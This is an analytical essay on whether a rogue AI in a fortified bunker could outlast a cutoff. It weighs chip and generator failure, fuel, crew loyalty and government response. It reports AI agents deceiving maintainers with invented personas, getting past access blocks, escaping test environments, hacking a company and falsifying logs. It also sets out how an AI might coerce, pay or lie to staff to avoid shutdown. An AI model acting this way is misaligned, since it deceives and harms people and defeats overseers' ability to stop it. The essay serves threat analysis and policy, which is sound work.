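The best-known record of chip failures is in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which includes a log of 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and blamed 148 on faulty GPUs and 72 on the GPUs' memory. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a GPU, Meta would have been losing about 9 percent of its GPUs a year. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reached the same figure and added that GPUs would probably fail more often as they aged.

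Meta's newer figures look better. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in the 32,000-GPU job, and attribute 155 of the 678 interruptions to GPU memory and 50 to faulty GPU computing. If each server held eight GPUs, as is usual, these two kinds of fault would affect about 3 percent of GPUs a year. Including every fault in devices on the servers' internal connections, only some of which were GPUs, raises the figure to about 5 percent. Faulty computing had been the leading cause of interruptions in the earlier system. Meta reduced it by fixing particular faults and quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs.

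A much smaller cluster of second-hand chips did better still. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 V100 GPUs, which Nvidia released in 2017. Only eight of the 58 recorded incidents needed new hardware. The replacements were one GPU, five ordinary processors and two network cards. One GPU failure is too few to base a rate on, but the list shows that GPUs may not be the part that runs short.

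All these figures include faults that don't permanently disable a chip. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over two and a half years. Many errors went away after engineers reset the GPU or rebooted the server, and servers were available 99.5 percent of the time on average. An AI that controlled the site's software could presumably do most of the restarting itself. It would need physical help only to replace broken parts, and a site with more chips than it needed could leave the broken ones in place.

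The Tom's Hardware article also includes a more pessimistic claim, that a heavily used GPU lasts three years at most. Goedecke traced it to an anonymous tweet quoting an anonymous Google engineer, whom a research firm had probably paid for an interview. He counters with Google's statement that some of its own AI chips are still running at full use after eight years, and with a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which went on sale in 2020. Both companies have an interest in saying their chips last. But if the five to seven years that AI Impacts gives were a hard limit, few eight-year-old chips would still be working. Firms often replace chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, which would matter much less to an AI that couldn't get newer ones.

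### Running on less

Suppose the AI needs only 100 of the site's 10,000 chips to stay dangerous. If 9 percent of the remaining chips fail each year, the number left after *t* years is 10,000 × 0.91^*t*. It falls to 100 when *t* = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.91), or after about 49 years. This estimate is unreliable because the failure rate would rise as the chips aged. But even if half the remaining chips failed each year, the AI would still have 100 after six and a half years. It could also keep most of the chips switched off as spares, which would reduce wear somewhat.

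The same approach makes a small fuel supply last much longer. If a site with 30 days of diesel at full load cuts its load to 1 percent (100 kilowatts), the fuel lasts 3,000 days, or about eight years. Cooling would also be easier, because the hall would take more than ten minutes to warm by a degree instead of seven seconds, and the surrounding rock would absorb much of the heat. The AI would keep running, but with far less computing power for its other plans.

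The fuel estimate is the weaker of the two. A data centre can't shrink everything in proportion, because it has to run ventilation, control systems, door locks and perhaps drainage pumps whether it has 100 chips working or 10,000. If those took 200 kilowatts on top of the 100, the fuel would last 1,000 days instead of 3,000. The generators would also be too large to run efficiently at such a low load. The Cummins model burns 141 litres an hour at a quarter of its continuous output, or about 0.34 litres per kilowatt-hour. Extending the figures on the data sheet downwards suggests around 65 litres an hour at 100 kilowatts, compared with 27 at a rate of 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour. Even without the extra 200 kilowatts, the fuel would then last less than three and a half years instead of eight, unless the AI had brought in a smaller engine.

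Both corrected figures are still longer than the fuel would stay reliable. After a year, the fuel would be highly prone to degrading. Load shedding would make the site burn fuel more slowly, but that would also give sludge more time to form in the tank, so somebody would have to keep filtering and treating the fuel.

The engines might not last even that long. At 100 kilowatts the site could run one of its six generators at a time and switch to the next when it failed. At 1,100 hours each, the six would last about 6,600 hours, or nine months, if nobody repaired them. Eight years of continuous running would mean about 65 breakdowns. An engineer, or a robot with the same skills, could fix many of these with a stock of injectors, filters and pumps. So if the AI kept a few mechanics after a cutoff, it might last for years on reduced power, but if everyone left, its generators would probably all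 fail within about a year, however much fuel remained.

Pumps and switchgear can fail even if the AI runs very few chips. A coolant pump can leak or seize while it is circulating very little heat. Shutting down 99 percent of the chips leaves 99 spares for every one in use, which is why the chip supply's estimated life is so long. But it doesn't provide a spare main switchboard, and the remaining hundred chips would need one as much as the original 10,000 did. Unless the designers installed a second switchboard, the AI couldn't route electricity around a failed one.

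Solar power would make the biggest difference to how long a site could run. An AI that needed 100 kilowatts could get it from a few thousand square metres of panels with batteries, without relying on ageing fuel or diesel engines. The site's running time would then depend on its inverters, batteries, pumps and switches, and it might run for many years with enough spares and somebody to fit them. The panels would still be exposed outside the walls, though. A small array is easier to guard than a big one, but it would be the AI's only power supply, and people besieging the site would know to attack it.

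### What a stockpile cannot cover

These calculations suggest that stockpiles could keep a sheltered AI running for longer than a week or two. An AI that had prepared well, kept a small crew and accepted a much smaller operation could plausibly last for years, but it would have to guess in advance what would break.

Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, has modelled the upkeep of a 1-megawatt data centre in orbit that robots maintain. He expects about 70 repairs a year for failed or worn-out parts, plus more than 300 planned replacements, many of which a besieged AI could skip. At the same rate, a 10-megawatt site would need about two repairs a day, not counting planned replacements. Orbit is harsher than a mountain because of radiation and flying debris, and the numbers come from a model rather than from experience. Still, even though each delivery takes a rocket, Turyshev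 bases his stock of spares on resupply every six months.

He sizes that stock with the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of random failures when the average is known. Rare parts need more spares relative to their expected failures. If a site expects 100 failures of a common part during a siege, about 125 spares make it 99 percent sure of having enough. If it expects one failure of an unusual valve, it needs four spares for the same confidence. A data centre also has many kinds of part. With 200 kinds, each 99 percent sure to last, the chance that none runs out is only 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. The AI could improve its chances by salvaging parts from equipment it had switched off, but this works only for parts it has in quantity.

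Some failures would also affect the spares. Salpekar and colleagues describe a bug in the built-in software of the storage drives in Meta's cluster that made them stop accepting new data. Spare drives of the same model would have the same bug. Meta could ask the manufacturer for a fix, but a sealed site would have to write its own. A capable AI might well manage that, but a bad batch of seals or bearings would be harder to deal with.

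When hardware fails, somebody has to work out what has gone wrong. Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions involving corrupted data to seven servers, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case the evidence was 32 wrong numbers among two trillion. An AI may be better than people at such searches. A Meta tool picked out the faulty server in 97.8 percent of about 1,500 faults that engineers planted. But an AI can search only what the sensors record. Cui and colleagues found one memory error that went on for 17 days because nobody was monitoring closely enough to reset the GPU. A leak behind a panel or a whining bearing might produce no data until something stops. Turyshev thinks people are most useful in space for work like this, on failures that no designer foresaw and damaged fittings that the usual tools no longer fit.

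An AI under siege also couldn't add to its stockpile, so if it began with 10,000 chips, it would have fewer every year, while its opponents could keep adding more. Meta's 2024 log came from a job on about 16,000 GPUs, and by 2026 Salpekar and colleagues were testing their system on 98,000.

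## Whether the people inside would leave

The second premise is that the staff would leave after a cutoff. Even a few mechanics who stayed could keep a sheltered AI running for years on reduced power. They might stay because the AI pays them well, threatens them, or has deceived them about who they work for, or because they fear what would happen if they stopped. How much this helps the AI depends on how many workers it needs.

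### How many people the AI needs

Cotra's guess of tens of millions of people is for the whole AI industry, and she thinks coercion becomes a serious worry once the number falls to thousands or hundreds. In their Asterisk conversation, she and Lee disagreed about whether it could fall that far. Lee thought robots might do 99 percent of many jobs, but people would still have to be on site for the last 1 percent, at places all over the world. If he is right, coercion also gets harder, because an AI that could lock a thousand people in one building could not do the same to a thousand people spread across forty countries.

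A besieged AI living off its stores has a much smaller problem. Suppose the 10-megawatt site from the fuel calculations needs ten people on duty around the clock to watch the control room, mend generators and pumps, and replace broken computers. A week has 168 hours, so each post takes just over four people on 40-hour weeks, and the site employs about 42, plus cover for holidays and illness. Under siege, 20 people could fill the posts by working 12-hour shifts every day. After load shedding, five might be enough. The ten posts are an assumption, but the crew would have to be far larger for Lee's point about scattered workers to apply. Feeding the crew is also easy compared with fuelling the generators. At 2 kilograms a day each, 40 people would eat about 29 tonnes of food in a year, roughly one lorry load.

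With numbers this small, a walkout has to be almost complete to stop the AI. Say the site has 40 staff, each of whom independently has an 80 percent chance of leaving, and the AI can get by with any five. The binomial distribution gives about a 92 percent chance that at least five stay, enough to keep the AI running. If each person has a 95 percent chance of leaving, that drops to about 5 percent.

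The calculation overstates the AI's chances in one respect. It counts any five people who stay, but the AI needs five with the right skills, such as being able to rebuild a fuel injector. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently. In practice they watch one another, so nearly everyone leaving or nearly everyone staying is more likely than the calculation suggests.

In the AI Impacts essay, Heninger thought a small group would be easier to win over than everyone with the skills an AI needs. The crew of one site is such a group, and the AI may even have helped select its members. Heninger's objection applies only once the AI needs something the crew can't make, such as new chips. For a well-stocked site, that could be many years after the cutoff.

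### Pay

Companies have already let AI agents recruit staff. Fortune (2026) described businesses that AI agents run for a company called Andon Labs. When a café needed a barista, the agent in charge advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. At a shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. But Andon Labs formally employs both and guarantees their pay, so they can complain to a human company if something goes wrong.

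RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets an AI agent hire people without a company in between. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* listed jobs such as counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads on the site, but Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public listing on 20 February and found 303. Those listings had room for 12,049 workers in total, exactly the number of "total bounties" on the site's home page, so the larger figures probably count places for workers rather than ads. About a third of the listings came through channels meant for software, though a person may have been behind some of them. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters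 as human, including every poster who used those channels, so a worker had no reliable way of knowing whether the employer was an AI.

Many people wanted the work anyway. The listings had drawn 50,953 applications, a median of 29 per listing, and offered a median payment of $25. Few of these applications seem to have led to a hire. Of the 37 listings that requesters had marked as completed, 35 had no record of anybody being hired. *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that its writer earned nothing.

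An employer that can't visit the workplace also has to ask for evidence that the work was done. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings from the end of May, nearly all from RentAHuman. Nearly half involved physical action, 37 percent required photographs as proof, and 31 percent required proof of identity. An AI in a bunker full of cameras could much more easily check that somebody had changed a filter.

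This is decent evidence that people will run errands for an employer they know nothing about, but weak evidence that an engineer would stay in a besieged bunker for one. The AI could offer more than $25. Paying 40 staff a million dollars each would cost $40 million a year, probably much less than the site's 10,000 chips cost. An AI that had earned or stolen some money could afford that, and before a cutoff the pay would probably keep most of the crew from asking awkward questions.

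After a cutoff, money gives the crew much less reason to stay. They can't spend it inside, banks can freeze their accounts, and they may face prosecution when they leave. The AI could send cryptocurrency to their relatives (a few RentAHuman listings already offer it) or promise a fortune once the siege ends, but nobody could enforce the promise. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI employer as a person, so a worker could hardly sue one. An engineer who stayed for the money would have to trust the AI a great deal, or expect it to win.

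### Deception and persuasion

Even after a government had publicly named the bunker, the AI could lie to the crew about the dispute. The crew of a military site expects to get orders by screen or phone, and the AI might control both. It could fake a message from their commander, or tell them that the people at the gate were enemy soldiers.

AI agents have already tried something like this outside the laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July. In ten of them, an agent took unrequested action against real people or organisations. Most of this came from one agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers, called maintainers, who approve changes to the code, then invented several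 people and used them to press one volunteer to accept the change. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it thought several attempts had come close to succeeding and that only human vigilance had stopped them. It also listed reasons for caution. Its staff had switched off the models' safety filters and given them open internet access. Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to think it couldn't do the task by legitimate means. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

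A bunker's crew would in some ways be easier to deceive than the volunteer, who could take unlimited time, look things up, ask other people and refuse without consequence. A crew with no outside line would have only the AI's word for what was happening outside. But the software agent needed only one person to approve one change, while a sheltered AI would have to keep its story going for months among people who ate together, compared notes and might hear a loudspeaker at the gate. If one of them found a forged order, the rest would soon know.

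The AI might not need to lie if it could argue well enough. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people discussed British policy questions or a charity by text message with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AIs moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

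In the charity experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, professional canvassers raised about 7p more per person and the AI about 21p more. The AI's advantage on policy questions seems to have come from the volume of its messages. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the debaters they had coached. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false.

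Those results are worrying for a crew that gets all its news from the AI, but giving up your freedom is a much bigger sacrifice than giving up 21p. The conversations were also between strangers and lasted about 15 minutes. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants in September, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

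A sheltered AI could renew the effect every day, though, and the researchers list repeated conversations as not yet properly tested. They also note that a persuasive AI still has to reach its audience. That favours the AI inside the bunker over a government trying to persuade the crew to leave, even if the government has an equally persuasive AI.

### Threats

The closest real case to a crew working under unwelcome control may be the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, which Russian soldiers captured in March 2022. The occupiers had weapons and wanted the plant to run, but the people who knew how to run it were mostly Ukrainians who wanted them gone. Much of the evidence comes from Ukraine's state nuclear company, Energoatom, and from Ukrainian officials, who are parties to the war. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that monitors nuclear sites,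 has confirmed that staff numbers fell sharply.

The Zaporizhzhia plant employed about 11,000 people before the invasion. Ukrainska Pravda's *We are like 21st-century slaves here* (2023) reported a year later that about 6,500 of them were still in Enerhodar, the town beside the plant. About 2,500 had signed contracts with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. More than 5,000 specialists had fled the town by 2025, according to Energoatom's figures in RBC-Ukraine's *Terror at Zaporizhzhia NPP*. Stimson Center's *The Enduring Risk of Human Error at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* quotes an IAEA count of 4,500 people working for the Russian operator, equal to about 41 percent of the old workforce. Some of them probably came from Russia. *Only a minority of Zaporizhzhia NPP employees* quotes Enerhodar's exiled mayor as saying that Rosatom sends in specialists from its other plants.

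Rosatom first tried to get staff to sign contracts. In a report by the Ukrainian human-rights group ZMINA, shift supervisor Dmytro Cheban said the Russians arrived with a list of names and prepared contracts, but most of the staff wouldn't cooperate. Threats followed, along with blackmail of relatives. According to a report covered by Kyiv Independent, workers were banned from leaving because of their expertise, and at least 226 residents were unlawfully detained, 78 of them plant employees.

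Energoatom's head, Petro Kotin, told AFP in October 2022 that Russian forces had captured more than 150 members of staff and still held about 50 (Space Daily, *About 50 Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant staff in Russian detention*). A month earlier, Michigan Public (2022) reported his account that soldiers had beaten one worker so badly that he died, and that another had been shot five times in his flat in front of his family. ZMINA's *Russian occupation of Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* names workers serving prison sentences of up to 18 years.

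This brutality kept thousands of people at work, but it drove away many of those who were hardest to replace. Kyiv Independent's *Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant left with just 22 reactor operators* says reactor operators need around ten years to learn the job. About 2,500 employees, including 15 licensed reactor operators, had refused contracts, and many were in hiding. Cheban said Rosatom had resorted to recruiting people off the street.

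Even so, in February 2024 Russia barred the last 120 Energoatom employees from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant and told the IAEA it had enough staff, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Bars Ukrainian Operators From Zaporizhzhia*. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, was less sure, and warned that even shut-down reactors need enough qualified people to operate and maintain them.

The last of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's six reactors stopped producing power in September 2022. A staff shortage was only one reason the reactors stayed off. Fighting kept cutting the plant's power lines, and the reservoir that supplied its cooling water drained after the Kakhovka dam collapsed in 2023. But a plant needs fewer people when its reactors are off and only the cooling is running, so the shutdown made the shortage easier to manage. An AI could similarly switch off most of its computers so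 that the remaining crew could maintain the rest.

A sheltered AI would lack much of what Russia used to keep the staff there. Russian forces controlled the town, the roads out and the workers' families, and Rosatom could send engineers from other plants. A bunker crew's relatives would normally live outside the walls, so the AI would need human allies, hacked systems or stolen secrets to threaten them. Stopping people from leaving would be easier, because a mountain vault may have only one or two doors.

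Workers forced to stay can also do damage. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The nuclear option* (2026), Ruslan Lavryk refused to sign with Rosatom and spent his time sabotaging equipment that Rosatom had brought in for live broadcasts on Russian state television. He is now one of at least 13 plant workers in Russian detention. In a data centre, one electrician with access to the main switchgear might do more damage by staying than by leaving. The AI could watch its staff constantly through cameras, but it would still have to let somebody near the switchgear to repair it.

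### Fear of what happens if they stop

Ukrainska Pravda reported that some staff at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant who refused to sign contracts with Rosatom still went to work because they wanted to keep the plant's radiation under control. Threats were only part of what kept them there. They would have had the same worry under any occupier.

The same thing happened at Chernobyl, where Russian forces arrived on 24 February 2022, the first day of the invasion. The plant's last reactor had closed in 2000, but its spent fuel still needed looking after. The shift on duty couldn't go home for nearly four weeks. The IAEA, relying on reports from Ukraine's nuclear regulator, put the number of technical staff and guards on site at about 210. On 20 and 21 March, colleagues from the nearby town of Slavutych came in to take over, although Russian soldiers still held the plant. Thirteen of the technical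 staff who could have left chose to stay.

Soldiers and a sense of duty both kept that first shift at work, and it is hard to tell how much each mattered. But the relief shift's decision to go in suggests that duty alone can bring skilled people into a place they have strong reasons to avoid.

But it didn't keep them working well. The IAEA reported that after nearly three weeks the shift had stopped repairing and maintaining safety equipment, partly because of exhaustion. The 20-person crew above, working 12-hour shifts with no days off, could tire in the same way. A trapped crew might keep basic operations running for a month but neglect the slow, skilled work, which the AI would need most over a siege of a year or more.

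If the staff of an ordinary data centre leave, the computers stop, but nobody nearby is poisoned. A bunker with its own reactor is different, because somebody would have to keep the fuel cool. But the crew could protect the public without serving the AI by shutting the reactor down and staying only to cool it. The reactors at Zaporizhzhia, for example, need power and staff in cold shutdown but produce no electricity. Unless the AI had another source of power, this would be almost as bad for it as the crew leaving.

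To use this fear, an AI would probably have to create something for the crew to be afraid of. It might run services that hospitals or banks relied on, so that switching it off would hurt people the crew cared about. Or it might threaten to release a weapon if the power failed. The crew would then have to decide whether it was bluffing, and would have no good way to find out. A decent person might well stay and keep the AI running, and outsiders might beg them to.

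### Withdrawing cooperation

In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp based a theory of resistance on rulers' dependence on people who could, in principle, stop obeying. He argued that a ruler's power comes entirely from other people's obedience, skills, knowledge and property. Even his ability to punish depends on police and soldiers who follow orders. If enough people refuse at once, Sharp argued, the ruler falls, however well armed he is.

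Sharp also listed reasons people obey, including habit, fear of punishment, self-interest, a sense of moral obligation, identification with the ruler, indifference, and a lack of confidence that refusing would work. The list covers most of the reasons a bunker crew might stay, but Sharp argued that none of them is fixed. People who obey out of fear or hopelessness may stop suddenly when they see others stop.

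In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. They attribute much of the difference to the number of people taking part, arguing that ordinary people find it easier to join a peaceful movement and that a large, diverse crowd is more likely to win over the soldiers sent to stop it.

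The record has since got worse. Chenoweth wrote in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2020 that since 2010 fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions and only 8 percent of violent ones had succeeded. Governments had become better at dividing and discrediting their opponents. The movements had also become smaller, and she thought they relied too much on street marches and too little on strikes and other ways of refusing to cooperate.

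Strikers in a bunker would at least be using the method she thinks movements neglect, against an AI that can't easily replace them. But the success rates of national movements don't apply directly to a bunker. A national movement is protected by its size, because the secret police can't arrest everybody. Among 40 people under constant surveillance, the AI would know who had spoken to whom, and could single out the first two or three who tried to organise the rest. Even in the better decades, nearly half of the nonviolent campaigns failed, and a plan that relies on the crew rising up would probably have worse odds than that.

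Each person inside may want to leave and still wait for somebody else to go first. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay compares hostile AIs to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks until it sees a real chance of winning together, and the comparison also fits a captive crew. If people outside publicly set a deadline and promised safe passage and no prosecution to anyone who came out by then, the crew would have a moment when they could act together, provided that they heard about it. A door that opens by hand from the inside and a telephone line the AI can't touch, both installed before anything went wrong, would make it far more likely that they could act on the offer.

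Sharp's claim that punishment depends on obedience is the part of his theory that fits an AI worst. If people guard the exits, they are maintainers like everyone else, and any of them might open the door. If the AI controls the locks and armed drones itself, it can punish people without anyone's consent, which no human ruler could do. The crew would still charge the drones and repair the locks, so the threat would weaken if they all stopped work together, but they would have to survive the first few days of refusing.

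## Whether governments would cut the site off in time, and hold

A walkout achieves little if diesel deliveries continue and the AI can hire new staff, so in practice governments would have to close the roads, pipes and cables to the site. They would have to notice that the AI had gone rogue, agree on what to do, act against a site that some state may badly want to keep running, and keep it cut off until its supplies ran out.

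Delay at any point lets the AI stockpile more supplies. In 2026, 83 days passed before the Australian government heard that an AI agent had broken into one of its websites. If the 10-megawatt diesel site, which burns 2,700 litres an hour, took in twice its normal deliveries for that long before anybody acted, it would store about 5.4 million litres, enough for another 83 days at full power. Any robots the AI was building would also be 83 days closer to doing the maintainers' work.

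### Noticing

The website was a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was using it to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked the agent from some information, but the agent got round the block. It reached files that weren't public, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government.

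Emails and text messages that a minister later released to parliament show where the delays occurred. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, at an address meant for public tip-offs, and nobody there saw the message for about 36 hours. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute both heard on 19 September, the institute after somebody in the minister's office texted to ask whether Services Australia had involved it.

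News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and 83 of those had passed before OpenAI sent its email. The government's nine days are a poor guide to how fast it would act in a crisis, because officials thought the breach had done little harm. The first 83 days are more worrying, because OpenAI had the evidence all along but took eight weeks to find it and four more to pass it on.

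A month after the Medicare breach, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. This attack came to light faster because the victim noticed it. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that an agent first tried to escape from its test environment around 9 July 2026 and was inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, called the FBI, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had hacked it, though it didn't know whose. OpenAI's staff found clues in their own logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first spoke about the attack on or around 20 July. OpenAI said the reporters' account contained several inaccuracies but didn't say what they were.

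Earlier, one agent had left notes that seemed to explain to future versions of itself how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and in some tests the monitoring systems had been disconnected. Satter and colleagues couldn't establish whether either episode was connected to the attack. People familiar with OpenAI's methods told them that its tests produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

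Nobody can close the gas line to a site they haven't identified, whereas Hugging Face could defend itself without knowing who the attacker was. The relevant delay for a cutoff is therefore the week or so it took to connect the attack with OpenAI.

A sheltered AI's owner would at least know where it was. But the logs of a military AI would probably be secret, so fewer people could check them, and the AI might tamper with them. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, describe a hypothetical agent that breaks into hundreds of organisations over several weeks while sending its operators false logs that show nothing wrong. The crew might give better warning than the logs if they chose to speak up, since they would see odd fuel orders or doors that no longer opened.

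In October 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, published ten practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, from preparation and detection to reporting. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, notes that the practices are voluntary, so they don't require any company to read its logs sooner.

### Agreeing on who did it

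*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how American officials and analysts handled a rogue AI in Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise. The organisers, who included Michael Vermeer, a contributor to RAND's extinction study, ran it four times from spring 2025 and published the results that October. Of the 50 players in all, 17 were current or former government officials and most of the rest were analysts. Each group spent two hours playing the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security.

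In the first half, a huge cyberattack hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government couldn't tell who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. The organisers now told the players that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents had no known motive and didn't communicate.

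The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to stop China from moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They thought the United States couldn't mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess would be damaging. Fear of further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive action before they knew who was responsible.

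If the AI were in a state's own bunker, other governments would find it harder to guess whether it had acted alone. They would know that a government that had ordered an attack would have a strong motive to say its AI had done so without orders.

Some measures seemed worthwhile whoever was to blame, including isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. That is encouraging, because governments could cut off a suspect site before anyone had proved the case against it. However, players in all four runs questioned whether the United States could shut down the affected machines on a wide scale, and they wanted a list of which infrastructure to unplug first. In the two runs that discussed the public's role, players couldn't agree whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

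The exercise can't show how long real officials would take to agree, because the organisers settled the argument for the players at half-time. The AI in the exercise was spread across the world's networks, which made it harder to isolate than an AI in one mountain, but no government was defending it. Four runs with small changes between them are better for learning what people argue about than for estimating how often they would make the right decision.

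Governments can also suspect AI when it has done nothing. In November 2026, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible. Mullin also said he was 98 percent certain that the outages weren't cyberattacks. Later explanations were a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. After a few false alarms like this, officials might be slower to believe a real one.

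Players in all four RAND runs wanted a private channel to China for such a crisis, and the US and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up for AI incidents. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes a fund manager who asked whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. The researcher Christopher LaRoche thought a hotline could help, but said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that an AI's intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack.

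### Acting against a site that a state wants

Colgan and colleagues conclude that even if the American government agreed that an AI in its own country had gone rogue, neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut off its electricity. They describe six responses in order of severity, beginning with monitoring. The developer could then disconnect the AI from its network or shut down the model, the operator could close the data centre, and the government could try to force network companies to disconnect it. Cutting the grid connection comes last because it is the least precise option and costs the most.

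If the firms involved refused to act, a government would realistically have to go through the courts, which takes time. Even an order to the electricity company might not stop the computers, since data centres in two recent events kept running on backup power after losing their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues also warn that an AI could help create these obstacles by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise shut it down.

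They had in mind a moderately dangerous AI in an ordinary commercial building, and they allow that governments might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. The law would probably matter even less at a military bunker, where the government owns the land and can give orders to at least some of the crew. But it might not want to give those orders. A state that put an AI inside a mountain did so because it expected an attack, and would have supplied fuel stores and a disciplined crew for the same reason.

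In wartime the AI might be running air defences or helping to choose targets, so cutting it off would mean fighting on without it. Its owners would have to weigh a suspected danger from the AI against an obvious one from the enemy. An AI trying to stay in service could make the choice harder by being very useful.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war unless somebody clearly defined which decisions stay with people. The American treasury secretary said Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. Such a rule also wouldn't make the person involved willing to switch the AI off.

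If the owner won't act, other governments have to. They could stop selling it chips and parts, but that would probably take years to have an effect. In a large country, the gas, electricity and food for an army base come mostly from inside its borders, and outsiders could interrupt those only by sabotage or attack.

### Sabotage between rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to use the same methods on each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state is in danger if its rival builds an overwhelmingly powerful AI, whether or not the rival keeps control of it, so the state will try to disable the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

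To disable the AI, a state could start by spying, then secretly tamper with its training or chips. It could move on to open cyberattacks on cooling or power, and then to missile strikes on data centres or power plants, though the paper says strikes are probably unnecessary. As a last resort, it could threaten things unrelated to AI.

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a bunker whose owner refused to act would still have powerful enemies. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably have studied its cooling and power supply long before anything went wrong, and might have cyberattacks ready. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest inspections and off-switches that several governments control jointly. A joint off-switch would be more useful against a rogue AI than any of the attacks, if the AI couldn't disable it.

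The same threat gives every state a reason to bury its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this but argue that doing so would not be worthwhile. Construction could take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be much harder, insiders and hackers could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree formally not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Without such an agreement, they warn, even a rumour of fortification could frighten a rival.

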